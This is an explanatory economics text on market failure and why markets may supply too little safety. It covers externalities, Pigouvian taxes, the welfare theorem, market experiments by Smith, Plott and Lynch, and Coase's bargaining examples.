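# Externalities, public goods and hidden information: where supply and demand falls short, and why markets can supply too little safety

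## The market model and the conditions it depends on

Supply and demand is the standard economic model of how a market arrives at a price and a quantity. Where many buyers and sellers trade the same good, the price tends towards the market equilibrium, where buyers want to buy as much as sellers offer. Under certain conditions the equilibrium is also efficient, which means that no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Much economic policy relies on this efficiency result. *The Limitations of Markets* (Goodwin, 2005) traces recommendations to privatise utilities and loosen business regulation back to it.

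A market failure occurs when voluntary trade leads to an inefficient outcome. In 1920 the Cambridge economist Arthur Cecil Pigou published a book analysing costs that fall on outsiders. Paul Samuelson wrote in 1954 about goods that benefit people who do not pay for them, Ronald Coase disputed Pigou's remedy in 1960, and George Akerlof examined markets in which buyers cannot judge quality in 1970. All three problems affect safety. A safer product may protect the person who pays for it or a stranger who does not, and rivals can often copy what one firm learns about preventing accidents. This section first describes a market without these problems, to make clear what goes wrong when they arise.

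### Price, quantity and surplus

Suppose a good has the demand curve P = 100 − Q and the supply curve P = 20 + Q, where P is the price in dollars and Q is the number of units. The demand curve ranks units by the most anyone would pay for them, which is $90 for the 10th and $70 for the 30th. The supply curve ranks them by marginal cost, the cost of making one more, which is $30 for the 10th and $50 for the 30th. The curves meet where 100 − Q = 20 + Q, at 40 units and a price of $60. At $70, buyers would want 30 units while sellers offered 50, and sellers with unsold stock would cut their prices. At $50, buyers would want 50 units while sellers offered 30, and buyers would bid the price up.

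Surplus is what buyers would have paid minus what the goods cost to make. The 10th unit is worth $90 and costs $30, so it yields a surplus of $60, and at the market price buyer and seller get $30 each. Later units yield less, and the 40th yields nothing. The total surplus is the area of the triangle between the two curves, ½ × 40 × 80 = $1,600, of which buyers and sellers each get $800. No other quantity gives a larger surplus, because a 41st unit would cost $61 and be worth only $59. *Gains from trade in competitive equilibrium*, in the free online textbook CORE Econ, makes the same argument with a city that buys 5,000 loaves of bread at €2 each. With fewer loaves, some people would go without bread even though they would have paid more than it cost to bake.

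Surplus counts a dollar of gain equally, whoever receives it. What people will pay depends on what they have, so a poor buyer with an urgent need may offer less than a rich buyer with a slight preference. An efficient outcome can therefore be very unfair, and CORE Econ treats fairness as a separate test.

### A cost that falls on outsiders

Now suppose each unit does $20 of harm to people who neither make nor buy it, as factory smoke does when it dirties a town's laundry. This harm is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and that the price does not reflect. Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* describes a person A who serves B for payment and in doing so also helps or harms others. A cannot charge those who benefit, and those who are harmed cannot make A compensate them.

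Buyers and sellers have no reason to count the $20, so they still trade 40 units at $60. The full cost of the Qth unit is now 40 + Q, and surplus is largest where 100 − Q = 40 + Q, at 30 units. The 40th unit is worth $60 to its buyer but costs $60 to make and causes another $20 in harm. The waste per unit rises steadily from zero at the 30th unit to $20 at the 40th, so the ten extra units reduce surplus by ½ × 10 × 20 = $100.

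Pigou proposed that the state tax activities that harm outsiders and subsidize those that benefit them. A tax equal to the harm that one more unit does to outsiders is now called a Pigouvian tax. With a $20 Pigouvian tax, the market settles at 30 units. Buyers pay $70 and sellers keep $50.

| | No tax, 40 units | $20 tax, 30 units |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers' surplus | $800 | $450 |
| Sellers' surplus | $800 | $450 |
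| Tax revenue | $0 | $600 |
| Harm to outsiders | −$800 | −$600 |
| Total | $800 | $900 |

Outsiders still suffer $600 of harm under the tax, because the first 30 units are worth more than they cost even with the smoke included, so they are still produced. Buyers and sellers together lose $700 from the tax, while the treasury gains $600 and outsiders gain $200. The winners could repay the losers and have $100 left over, but the tax does not require them to. In the example in CORE Econ's *Solving the problem*, a tax also leads to an efficient outcome but leaves the polluters poorer than before.

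Some losses to outsiders, such as those that competition causes rivals, are not market failures. When a cheaper method of production drives down a price, the owners of the old equipment lose money. Pigou called it a fallacy to count this loss as a social cost, as some writers of his day wanted to do. Customers gain whatever the old producers lose through the lower price, so railways should not have had to compensate canals.

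Setting the right tax takes knowledge that governments may not have. CORE Econ uses the hypothetical example of banana plantations whose pesticides damage fishing grounds downstream. The plantations grow 80,000 tons a year and sell them at $400 a ton, but the efficient output, counting the fishermen's losses, is 38,000 tons. At that output one more ton does $105 of damage, so the correct tax is $105 a ton. An official who measured the damage at the current output of 80,000 tons would find that one more ton does $275 of damage. A tax of $275 would leave growers $125 a ton, and the industry would shut down because even the first ton costs $200 to grow. The official therefore has to know the damage at an output that nobody has yet observed. An example with a constant harm of $20 per unit leaves out this difficulty, because one more unit does the same damage at every output.

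The choice of what to tax also matters. If producers in the $60 market could eliminate the smoke for $5 a unit, making clean units would raise the largest possible surplus from $900 to about $1,406. A $20 tax on every unit sold would not achieve this, because clean and dirty units would be taxed the same. A tax on the smoke would, because a producer could spend $5 to avoid paying $20. CORE Econ applies this reasoning to chlordecone, the real pesticide on which it modelled its example. Planters in Guadeloupe and Martinique had alternatives to chlordecone, so it made sense to tax or restrict the chemical rather than bananas. Chlordecone appeared on a list of carcinogens in 1979, but the government did not ban it until 1993, and it may remain in the soil for 700 years.

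Coase objected that a tax may be unnecessary, since the two sides can sometimes bargain their way to the efficient outcome by themselves.

### The first welfare theorem

Before the smoke, trade in the $60 market reached the efficient quantity even though no one aimed for it. The first welfare theorem generalizes this result. A competitive equilibrium is efficient if buyers and sellers take prices as given and there is a market for everything that anyone cares about. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu each published a modern proof in 1951. Arrow (1970), in *Political and Economic Evaluation of Social Effects and Externalities*, called the requirement about markets "universality of markets". It means that a person's well-being depends only on what that person buys at the going prices, and that no firm's production possibilities depend on what others decide.

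The proof starts by supposing that a rearrangement of the economy could make Ann better off and nobody worse off. Ann could not have afforded her new collection of goods at market prices, or she would have bought it already. Nobody else's new collection can be cheaper than the old one, because that person could have bought it and spent the leftover money on something more. So everyone's new collections together cost more at market prices than the old ones did. But firms were already choosing the most profitable production at those prices, so the economy cannot produce a collection of goods worth more, and the rearrangement is impossible.

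Every step of the argument uses a price, so it would fail at the start if Ann's gain were cleaner air, which nobody sells. She had nowhere to buy cleaner air, so we cannot infer from her not buying it that it would cost more than it is worth.

Textbooks cut up the requirements in different ways. CORE Econ has four "stringent conditions", Goodwin a longer list that includes free entry and mobile labour. Four conditions do most of the work:

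- Sellers compete, and no buyer or seller is large enough to move the price.
- A market exists for everything people care about.
- No transaction has unpriced effects on other people.
- Buyers know what they are buying.

Externalities break the condition that no transaction has unpriced effects on others. A public good is one that a person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop non-payers from using. People can therefore enjoy it while leaving others to pay, which economists call free riding, so there is no working market for something people want. Asymmetric information, where one side of a deal knows something relevant that the other does not, breaks the condition that buyers know what they are buying. Akerlof's example is a used car whose faults only the seller knows.

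Arrow showed how the conditions overlap. One can treat the effect of each person's consumption on each other person as a separate good with its own price. An externality is then a missing market, and if all such markets existed, the theorem would hold again. Counted this way, an economy of 1,000 people and one ordinary good would have a million goods. There are two obstacles to creating these markets. Nobody can deliver clean air to one household and withhold it from the house next door, and each of these personal goods has exactly one buyer and one seller, so the new markets would not be competitive.

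Arrow also argued that ignorance alone need not make a market inefficient. If neither an insurer nor its customers know who is likely to die young, the insurance they trade can still be efficient. The problem arises when the customers know and the insurer does not.

A market that meets all the conditions is efficient, so any inefficiency means that at least one condition has failed. The university lecture slides *GE Analysis* (2025) use the theorem in this way, to diagnose inefficiency. The theorem doesn't measure the damage, though, and in real economies some condition nearly always fails. Joseph Stiglitz, who did much to develop the economics of information, wrote that when markets are incomplete and information is imperfect, the outcome is "almost never" efficient, even by a standard that allows for those limits. But in *Incentives, Information, and Organizational Design*, Stiglitz also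 held that the traditional model understates what markets do well, such as gathering information and giving people reasons to act on it. Arrow cautioned that any system that replaces a market has running costs of its own, and that a government that allocates goods without prices may need studies of what people want that are impossible to carry out. A failed condition is therefore a reason to ask how large the loss is and whether the remedy would cost less.

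### Three parts of safety

The pressure valve on a gas boiler in a block of flats provides safety for the buyer when it protects the family that bought the boiler. It also provides safety for third parties, because it protects the neighbours upstairs, who had no part in the sale. If the manufacturer spent a year finding out why valves stick, its findings would be safety knowledge, which any producer can reuse.

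The manufacturer can charge the family for its own protection, so a market will supply that protection as it supplies heat, as long as the family can tell a good valve from a bad one. If it cannot, a manufacturer that fits cheap valves can charge the same price as one that fits good ones. This problem is called asymmetric information. The neighbours' protection is an externality even when everyone is well informed, because the family, though it may care about the people upstairs, will seldom pay as much for their safety as they would.

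A comparison in Pigou shows why the distinction between customers and strangers matters so much. A tenant farmer invests too little in improving the land because the landlord gets the benefit when the lease ends. Landlord and tenant can reduce that loss by writing compensation into the lease. But changing a contract can't repair harm to someone outside it, so Pigou looked to the state in those cases. Similarly, a boiler maker can offer the family a warranty, but it has no contract with the neighbours. Steven Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* also treats firms' liability to strangers separately from their liability to customers.

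Safety knowledge has the features of a public good. Pigou's examples of services that benefit people who do not pay for them included lighthouses, private parks that freshen a city's air and lamps at front doors that also light the street. He considered scientific research and industrial improvements the most important case. An inventor often can neither patent an improved process nor keep it secret, so competition soon passes the gain on to the public through lower prices. Similarly, a boiler maker that discovers why valves stick protects the customers of every competitor that hears of it, but receives no payment from them.

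### How much a firm spends on safety

A small calculation links all three. Suppose a firm spends s on safety, and the expected harm, meaning the probability of accidents multiplied by the damage they do, is 100/s, with both amounts in millions of dollars. Spending 5 leaves expected harm of 20, for a total cost of 25. Spending 20 cuts the harm to 5, but the total is again 25. The efficient level of spending is 10, where harm is also 10 and the total cost is at its minimum of 20. An extra dollar of spending prevents 100/s² dollars of harm, which at s = 10 is one dollar.

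A firm that had to pay for all the harm would choose to spend 10 on its own. Suppose it bears only a quarter of the harm, through lawsuits, lost customers or higher insurance premiums, and the victims bear the rest. The firm now minimises s + 25/s and spends 5. Another dollar would still prevent four dollars of harm, but it would save the firm only one. Safety is therefore underproduced, meaning that spending stops while another dollar would still prevent more than a dollar of expected harm to everyone affected. Spending 5 instead of 10 saves the firm 2.5 and costs the victims 7.5.

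If the firm bears a share b of the harm, it minimises s + 100b/s and chooses s = 10√b, which is √b times the efficient amount.

| Share of harm the firm bears | Spending | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 81% | 9 | 11.1 | 20.1 |
| 25% | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 101 |

Total cost hardly changes near the efficient point. A firm that escapes the cost of a fifth of the harm it does adds almost nothing to the total, but one that escapes nearly all of it multiplies the total by five. So the practical question in any market is what share of the harm the firm bears. For harm to buyers, that share can come close to 100%, because customers who see a danger will pay less for the product. For harm to third parties, it depends mostly on courts and regulators.

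The same arithmetic applies to safety knowledge, even if every firm pays for every accident it causes. Suppose four equal firms each cause a quarter of an industry's expected harm, which totals 100/S, where S is their combined spending on research that all of them can use. Another dollar of research saves each firm 25/S², which falls to one dollar when S reaches 5, so no firm wants to spend more after that. If one firm has already spent 5, the other three spend nothing. The industry therefore spends half the efficient amount, even though its victims receive full compensation.

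The square root is specific to this harm function. If expected harm is 100/s², a firm that bears a quarter of it spends 63% of the efficient amount. If harm shrinks by a constant proportion with each dollar, as in 100e^(−s/10), the same firm spends 40%, and a firm that bears a tenth of the harm or less spends nothing. The direction of the effect is much safer to predict than its size, because a firm that bears less of the harm never has reason to spend more on preventing it.

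However, a firm that bears only part of the harm may have reason to spend as much on safety as one that bears all of it, because some precautions cannot be bought in part. If a $1 million valve prevents $10 million of expected harm and no further precaution is worth its price, a firm that bears a quarter of the harm will still fit the valve because doing so saves it $2.5 million, but a firm that bears a twentieth will not, because it would save only $500,000.

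## Trading experiments: where supply and demand predicts well and where it fails

A buyer knows what a good is worth to them and a seller knows what it costs them, but neither can see the demand and supply curves that are supposed to set the price. An economist watching a real market usually cannot see them either, which makes it hard to check whether trade ends up where the curves cross. In 1955 Vernon Smith, an economist at Purdue University, began running experiments in which he set the curves himself, by giving each buyer a card stating what the good was worth to them and each seller a card stating what it cost them.

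### Smith's markets

Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, reported ten experiments, most with undergraduates during a class. Smith randomly divided each group into buyers and sellers of an imaginary good. Each buyer's card showed the most that the buyer could pay for one unit, each seller's card showed the least that the seller could accept, and nobody saw anyone else's card. Anyone could raise a hand and call out an offer to buy or sell, and anyone on the other side could accept it. The two then left the market for that period. After five to ten minutes, Smith closed the market, then reopened it with the same cards. Economists now call this format a double auction because both buyers and sellers call out prices.

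The first test had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, with cards running from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. The curves crossed at six units and a price of $2.00, but the rules didn't force the traders to reach that outcome. As Smith pointed out, the $3.25 buyer could have traded with the $3.25 seller, the $3.00 buyer with the $3.00 seller, and so on. That would have made 11 sales with no gain for anybody, whereas the six sales at the equilibrium yield a total surplus of $7.50. The average prices over the five periods were $1.80, $1.86, $2.02, $2.03 and $2.03, and the last period had exactly six sales.

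Smith measured how far prices were from the predicted price, as a percentage of the predicted price. In the first test, this figure fell from 11.8% to 3.5%. In a class of graduate students, it was below 1% by the third trading period.

Supply and demand predicted less well in two tests. In one, every seller had the same cost of $3.10, and prices settled about 20 cents above the predicted $3.10. Sellers gained nothing by selling at cost, and these students were not playing for money. When Smith repeated the design with cash profits plus five cents per trade, every sale in the third period was at $3.10. In the other test, only sellers could call out prices, roughly as in a shop. The first buyers paid $2.69 to $2.80, far above the equilibrium of $2.25, then watched later units sell for $2.00. They refused high offers after that, and the average price in the last two periods was $2.12. Once Smith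 let buyers call out prices as well, the market moved back towards the equilibrium.

Smith tentatively concluded that, even with few traders, prices tend strongly towards the equilibrium if nobody can collude and everyone hears all the bids, offers and sales. His experiments also kept the supply and demand curves fixed for several periods, which seldom happens in real markets. When Smith suddenly raised demand among the graduate students, the average price rose to $3.68, above the new equilibrium of $3.45, then fell to $3.52 in the next period.

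### Two thousand classroom experiments

Ten experiments with one economist's students are weak evidence for a general claim. *Evidence of general economic principles of bargaining and trade* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2020) analyses about 2,000 classroom experiments that teachers ran between 2013 and 2017 on MobLab, an online teaching platform. The data include 9,023 periods of double-auction trading, most of them in North America.

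In the most common design, five buyers and five sellers could each trade up to three units, and the theory predicted 13 sales at a price between 110 and 114. Across all the designs, prices at the start of a period averaged 15.3% above the equilibrium and converged to 1.7% above it. The number of sales was about 10% lower than predicted. Traders captured 81.5% of the possible surplus on average, and the figure is about 92% in the study's fitted model for classes that keep repeating the same market. Nearly half of the lost surplus came from trades that would not happen at equilibrium and that displaced better ones. The rest came from profitable trades that nobody made. Final prices differed little between countries, although offers in the study's two-person bargaining game differed a good deal.

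The traders may not have needed much skill to achieve this. A price rise from one sale to the next tended to be followed by a fall, with a correlation of −0.46 between successive changes. A theory in which traders bid at random but never trade at a loss predicts −0.5. Much of the order within a period therefore seems to come from the rules of the auction. But random bidding doesn't explain why the students' prices settled down with repetition, because random bidders learn nothing from one period to the next.

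Some of this success reflects the choice of designs. Teachers often want to show a class that markets converge, and none used a design that gives buyers and sellers very unequal shares of the surplus. Earlier work found that such designs converge slowly. Few of the students played for money. Two of the authors own stakes in MobLab, though the team has published its data. With those reservations, supply and demand predicts behaviour here about as well as any theory in social science does, without any parameters fitted to the results.

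### Trades that harm the other traders

In the smoke example, the theory predicts that buyers and sellers will trade 40 units whether or not each unit harms strangers. This prediction could fail because people often care about the harm they do, and traders in an experiment can see the people they harm across the room. *Externalities and Corrective Policies in Experimental Markets* (Plott, 1983) tested the prediction with six buyers and six sellers who kept the money they earned. Every sale reduced the earnings of all 12 traders, and each had a schedule showing how much they would lose as the number of sales rose.

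The supply and demand curves, which left out the harm, crossed at 24 units and $2.44. Counting the harm, the best quantity was 13 units. The traders behaved as if the harm did not exist. Over the last two periods of each of two sessions, they sold 24 units three times and 26 units once, at average prices within about two cents of $2.44.

The traders' incentives explain this result. Near 24 units, one more sale cost each of the 12 people about four cents, or about 48 cents in total. The buyer and seller each received a five-cent commission from the experimenter, which more than covered their own losses, while the other ten people bore the rest. A trader who held back would have lost the commission, and someone else might have made the sale anyway. Because trading took place through public calls to buy and sell, the group also had no way to agree to trade less, unlike the parties in bargaining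 experiments.

Plott then tried three remedies, in two sessions each. The first was a Pigouvian tax on sellers of about 35 cents a unit. The second was a limit of 13 sales, after which the market closed. The third was a set of 13 licences that sellers needed to make sales and that anyone could buy or resell. Efficiency here means the group's earnings after subtracting the harm, as a percentage of the most it could have earned.

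| Rule | Units sold, final period | Average price, final period | Efficiency, third period onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 24 | $2.43 | −44.5% |
| Fixed limit | 13 | $2.38 to $2.40 | 34.4% |
| Tax | 13 to 14 | $2.68 to $2.69 | 93.3% |
| Tradable licences | about 13 | $2.65 to $2.69 | 98.3% |

The negative figure means that, without a policy, the traders as a group ended up worse off than if nobody had traded.

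The fixed limit produced exactly the right quantity but wasted about two thirds of the possible gain. Everyone hurried to trade before the 13 places ran out, and a random draw settled the many ties, so the places went to whoever was quick or lucky, including sellers with high costs and buyers who valued the good little. A tax discourages these traders in particular. Licences have the same effect if they can be resold, because low-cost sellers can pay more for them than high-cost sellers can. If Plott had banned resale, efficiency under the licences could not have exceeded 46%.

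The gap between the tax and licence results means little, because many of the licence traders had taken part in market experiments before and the tax traders had not. Plott also set each policy using the correct number from the start, which the regulator of the banana plantations would not have. The experiment therefore compares how well the three policies work with good information, but doesn't test how a regulator would get it.

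Plott compared what each of the 12 positions earned under each policy to work out how a majority vote would go. The fixed limit, though the least efficient of the three remedies, would have beaten the licences by six to five and tied with the tax.

### Quality that buyers cannot see

When buyers cannot judge a product before paying, the harm falls on someone who agreed to the deal, unlike in Plott's experiments, where it fell on bystanders. Lynch, Miller and colleagues (1986), in *Product Quality, Consumer Information and "Lemons" in Experimental Markets*, studied this case in 21 markets with students in Boston and Pasadena. Buyers and sellers sat in separate rooms, and the experimenters relayed bids and offers by citizens' band radio.

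Each seller could supply two units a period and chose whether each would be a "Super" or a "Regular". In most markets a Super cost 120 francs to supply and a Regular cost 20, in a laboratory currency that the students exchanged for dollars. A buyer's first Super was worth 330 francs and the second 300, compared with 180 and 165 for Regulars. With eight buyers and six sellers, 12 Supers would yield a surplus of 2,400 francs and 12 Regulars only 1,860, or 78% as much. Everyone did better if the sellers supplied Supers, but any one seller could save 100 francs by delivering a Regular to a buyer who had paid for a Super.

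When sellers were anonymous and could make no claims about quality, 384 of the 399 units sold were Regulars. Prices soon fell to about 165 francs, which is what buyers will pay when they expect a Regular. Akerlof's model of the used-car market predicts this outcome. The traders captured 72% of the possible surplus.

The experimenters then enforced warranties, so a seller who advertised a Super had to deliver one. Of the 308 units sold under this rule, 275 were Supers, and efficiency averaged more than 95%. Efficiency rose at once in all eight markets where Lynch and colleagues introduced the rule partway through, and fell at once in all three where they withdrew it. When sellers could choose whether to offer a warranty, 64 of the 65 Supers they sold carried one, since a seller with a Super had good reason to prove it.

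Sellers' promises were worth almost nothing in periods when nobody enforced them. Sellers in those periods delivered 105 Regulars and falsely advertised 61 of them as Supers. Lynch and colleagues concluded that buyers learned to ignore every claim, including the honest ones, and so were not really fooled. This left sellers of true Supers with no way to stand out.

Defenders of markets would expect reputation to solve this problem without a regulator. In many of the markets, buyers could see which seller they were dealing with and soon learned what that seller had delivered. This helped some groups a great deal, particularly students at the California Institute of Technology, and hardly helped others. To build a good reputation, a seller first had to sell Supers at Regular prices, losing the extra 100 francs, and buyers did not reliably reward this. On 25 occasions, a seller delivered a Regular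 at a price that only a Super could justify and then made the very next sale at such a price too. *The Robustness of Lemons in Experimental Markets*, a 2022 study, gives the result some independent support. It repeated the experiment in an updated form and again found that fixed seller identities were not enough to solve the problem.

In two markets, one of them with a single seller, the experimenters cut the extra cost of a Super from 100 francs to 20 or 25. Sellers in both had been delivering almost nothing but Regulars, and they began to deliver many more Supers. A seller gains much less by cheating when a Super costs little more to supply than a Regular.

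The laboratory warranties were close to ideal, because the experimenter always knew a unit's grade and enforced every promise at no cost. Even buyers without a warranty learned the grade within minutes. A customer who buys protection against a rare accident may wait years to find out whether it works, which should make a reputation for safety harder to build than one for selling Supers.

### The dispute over "economism"

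James Kwak, a law professor, argued in the book *Economism* (2017) that people who use the introductory model in policy debates forget the conditions it depends on. A reviewer in *Regulation*, a magazine published by the libertarian Cato Institute, disputed this. People often conflate two complaints in such arguments: that supply and demand predicts prices badly, and that the prices it predicts are wrongly assumed to be efficient.

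The experiments give the first complaint little support, at least for markets with open bidding and stable conditions, but they cannot show that wages or rents behave the same way. Smith's market in which only sellers quoted prices is a reason for caution, since most shops sell this way. Predicting whether a minimum wage reduces employment takes evidence from labour markets.

Kwak's point about forgotten conditions belongs mainly to the second complaint, and there the experiments support it. Plott's traders came within about two cents of the predicted price but ended up collectively poorer than if they had not traded. In the anonymous markets for Supers and Regulars, the price settled near 165 francs, as predicted for a market in Regulars. Both markets would have looked orderly from the price records alone, which did not show the harm to other traders or the fact that nobody was selling Supers.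 An accurate price forecast is therefore no evidence that the outcome is efficient. Judging efficiency requires finding out who else bears a cost and what the buyers knew.

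## Cattle, crops and a noisy confectioner: Coase on harm between neighbours

The traders in Plott's experiment harmed one another partly because they had no way to agree to trade less, but neighbours can usually talk. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) asked what happens when the person who causes a harm and the person who suffers it can strike a bargain, and concluded that economists had been too quick to recommend a Pigouvian tax. He made the argument without equations, using a herd of cattle, a field of crops and several old English lawsuits.

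### The third steer

A rancher and a farmer own neighbouring land with no fence between them, and the cattle stray into the crops. The crop sells for $1 a ton, and a fence would cost $9 a year. Coase assumed these losses:

| Steers in the herd | Crops lost each year | Loss added by the last steer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 ton | $1 |
| 2 | 3 tons | $2 |
| 3 | 6 tons | $3 |
| 4 | 10 tons | $4 |

Suppose first that the rancher is liable for the damage. With two steers the rancher owes the farmer $3 a year, and with three steers $6, so the third steer adds $3 to the bill. With four steers the bill would be $10, so the rancher would put up the $9 fence instead.

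Now suppose the rancher doesn't have to pay for crop damage. The third steer destroys $3 of the farmer's crops a year, so the farmer would pay up to $3 a year to have the herd cut from three to two. Keeping the steer means giving up that payment, so it costs the rancher $3 a year, the same as if the law made the rancher pay for the damage.

If the third steer earns $4 a year before any payment for crops, a liable rancher keeps it, pays $3 for the extra crops it destroys and is $1 better off. A rancher who is not liable also keeps it, because the farmer will not offer more than $3 to have it removed. If the steer earns only $2, a liable rancher doesn't keep it, and one who is not liable would accept $2.50 from the farmer to get rid of it. The law affects who is richer but not the number of cattle. In the $4 case, the three steers destroy $6 of crops a year, so the farmer is $6 a year worse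 off if the rancher is not liable than if he is.

Coase checked whether the result depends on the herd that the rancher threatens to keep. Facing four steers, the farmer would fence the land for $9 rather than lose $10 of crops, so the farmer would pay at most $9 to be rid of all the cattle, $6 to face only two steers and $3 to face only three. The farmer would therefore still pay $3 more to face two steers than three. Coase admitted that a rancher might keep extra animals for a while to extract a larger payment, but he expected this to stop once the two had made a deal.

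The farmer's plans can change too. Suppose a piece of land yields a crop worth $12 that costs $10 to grow, and the cattle destroy $3 of it. A rancher who is liable for the damage pays the $3, so the farmer still makes $2 a year and has no reason to stop planting. But the crop still costs $10 to grow, and only $9 of it survives. Both would be better off if the rancher paid the farmer $2.50 a year to leave the land unplanted. If the rancher had to pay for damage and the two could not renegotiate, the farmer would keep growing a crop that costs more than it yields.

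### The confectioner and the doctor

Coase found the same problem in *Sturges v. Bridgman*, which an English court decided in 1879. A confectioner in Wigmore Street, London, ground ingredients with two large mortars, one of which had stood in the same place for more than 60 years. A doctor moved into a neighbouring house in Wimpole Street and, eight years later, built a consulting room at the end of the garden, against the wall of the confectioner's kitchen. The noise and vibration were too great for the doctor to listen to patients' chests there. The doctor sued, and the court ordered the confectioner to stop.

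The court's order need not have silenced the mortars. Coase gave no figures, but suppose that using them was worth £300 a year to the confectioner and that a quiet room was worth £200 a year to the doctor. After losing the case, the confectioner could have offered the doctor £250 a year to put up with the noise. If the confectioner had won, the doctor would have offered at most £200 a year for silence and the confectioner would have refused, so the mortars would have stayed in use either way. If a wall costing £50 a year would have deadened the noise, it too would have been built either way. The confectioner would have paid for it if the doctor held the right, and the doctor would have paid if not.

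Coase argued that harm between neighbours is reciprocal. He thought it wrong to frame the case as the confectioner harming the doctor, as most people would, because stopping the noise harms the confectioner. The mortars had troubled almost nobody until the doctor built a consulting room beside them. The only earlier complaint in the record came from an invalid lady, who about thirty years before had asked the confectioner not to start before eight in the morning. The nuisance arose only because the mortars and the consulting room were side by side. Coase thought the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm.

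This reasoning is about costs and doesn't settle who deserves compensation. Someone can accept that the doctor and the confectioner both caused the nuisance and still think that a person who was there first, or who only wants to be left alone, has the better moral claim. In *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, a history of the idea, Medema (2020) suggests that reciprocity, the view that both sides cause the harm, may be the most controversial part of Coase's article.

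Coase also used reciprocity to argue against the standard tax. Suppose a factory's smoke does $100 of damage a year, a device that stops the smoke costs $90, and the residents could avoid the damage for $40 by moving or taking precautions. A $100 tax leads the factory to install the device, so preventing the harm costs $50 more than necessary. The government could fix this by also taxing the residents for the cost their presence imposes on the factory. Coase also considered a single tax based on the fall in the value of production caused by the smoke, rather than on the damage, but could not imagine how anyone would collect the data for it. Similarly, a safety rule aimed only at the producer can miss a cheaper precaution that the victim could take, though many people exposed to a danger have no such option.

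### What a deal costs

So far we have assumed that the two neighbours can bargain for free, which Coase called "a very unrealistic assumption". Someone who wants a deal has to find out whom to deal with, approach them, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. The costs of these steps are called transaction costs, and Coase thought they were often high enough to prevent deals that would otherwise take place.

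When making a deal costs money, the law does affect the outcome. The steer that earns the rancher $2 destroys $3 of crops, so removing it produces a gain of $1. If negotiating costs $1.50, the rancher and the farmer won't make a deal. A rancher who is liable for the damage won't keep the steer, which is the efficient result, but one who owes nothing will keep it, wasting a dollar a year.

Readers remembered Coase's example of costless bargaining over cattle better than his discussion of transaction costs. The economist George Stigler, a colleague of Coase's at the University of Chicago, coined the name "Coase theorem" in a 1966 textbook. Medema describes the bargaining result as "a useful fiction" that Coase used against Pigou's followers, and calculates that about two thirds of the article concerns a world in which coordination is costly. Medema also distinguishes two claims that people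 often confuse. The first is that if people are rational and there are no transaction costs, bargaining leads to an efficient outcome whoever holds the right at the start. The second is that the outcome is the same whoever holds the right, which requires further conditions, including that wealth does not limit what people can offer.

That condition matters a great deal when the harm is serious. Suppose a factory would earn $20,000 by releasing fumes, and its neighbour would not accept them for less than $50,000 but has only $5,000 to spend. If the neighbour has the right to clean air, the factory will not buy it, because the price is more than the fumes would earn. If the factory has the right to release fumes, the neighbour cannot afford to stop it. Both outcomes are efficient, because neither leaves a deal that both sides would accept.

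### Why many victims make bargaining harder

Coase's examples involve two parties. Suppose instead that smoke from a factory does $30 of harm a year to each of 1,000 households, and that a filter would cost $10,000 a year. The filter is well worth buying, since it would prevent $30,000 of harm. If the factory has the right to emit smoke, the households must raise the money themselves. Each could contribute $10 and come out ahead, but one household's $10 hardly affects whether the filter gets bought, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Even if every household eventually agreed to contribute, contacting, persuading and collecting from them might cost $25 each, or $25,000 in all. With the filter, the total would be $35,000, which is more than the harm.

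Giving the households the right creates the opposite difficulty. Suppose no filter exists and the factory earns $100,000 from an activity that makes the smoke. It could pay every household $30, or $30,000 in all, and still keep $70,000. But if it needs every household's consent, the last one to sign can demand thousands of dollars, so each household has a reason to delay signing.

Coase thought government regulation was particularly likely to improve matters when smoke affects many people, because private deals then cost so much to arrange. The same difficulty applies to the safety of third parties. A boiler maker would have to find and make a deal with every upstairs neighbour, and a motorist cannot negotiate with the pedestrians who may one day step into the road, because nobody knows who they will be.

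### Tests in the laboratory, on the range and in the orchard

Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer ran the first explicit laboratory test of the Coase theorem in 1982 (described in Deryugina, Moore and Tol, 2020, *Applications of the Coase Theorem*). One member of a small group, the "controller", had the right to choose among several sets of cash payments to the players, one of which had the largest total. The others could offer the controller part of their earnings to choose differently, and the experimenter enforced any agreement. With a single controller and payoffs that everyone could see, the players reached the largest total in 89.5% of 114 decisions. They did so much less often when they had limited information or shared control.

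That first design could not tell whether people wanted the largest total or a fair split of the money. Glenn Harrison and Michael McKee corrected this in 1985 and found efficient outcomes in 97% of cases. Later work summarised by Deryugina and colleagues found that time limits and transaction costs reduce success and that face-to-face talks increase it. These experiments show that people usually find a good bargain when the theorem's assumptions hold, but they can't show how often the assumptions hold, because an experimenter who enforces every contract for free removes much of what makes real bargains hard.

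In the most direct field test, the law professor Robert Ellickson took Coase's own example and interviewed ranchers and their neighbours in Shasta County, California. Cattle owners were liable for damage on a neighbour's unfenced land in some parts of the county, and generally not liable in others. *Of Coase and Cattle* (Ellickson 1986) found that this difference did not affect how people used their land, as the theorem predicts, but the reason was high transaction costs. Learning the law and going to court cost more than most disputes were worth, so residents ignored the legal rule and followed a local norm that owners should answer for their animals. A neighbour who broke the norm could expect gossip and, eventually, retaliation.

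Shasta County therefore supports Coase's broader view that people find ways to manage harm without the state, but it isn't evidence that they bargain from their legal rights. Caplan (1992), in a review of the book that grew out of the fieldwork, likewise stresses how hard most people find it to learn the law. Such norms depend on people expecting to remain neighbours. A rancher who lets cattle ruin a neighbour's garden will need that neighbour's help next winter, but a chemical company may never meet the people who live downwind.

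Beekeepers and growers are neighbours who did write contracts. The economist James Meade argued in 1952 that apple growers feed beekeepers' bees and the bees pollinate the apples without either side paying the other, so the market would supply too little of both. In *The Fable of the Bees*, Cheung (1973) found an established pollination trade in Washington State, where some telephone directories listed the service in the Yellow Pages. Growers paid more for hives when a crop needed pollinating and yielded little honey, and less when the bees could make plenty of honey from it.

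Rucker, Thurman and Burgett (2012) put the pollination fees paid to American beekeepers at about $350 million a year. The BBC's *What can bees teach economists about how markets work?* reports that beekeepers move 85% of the country's two million commercial hives to pollinate crops.

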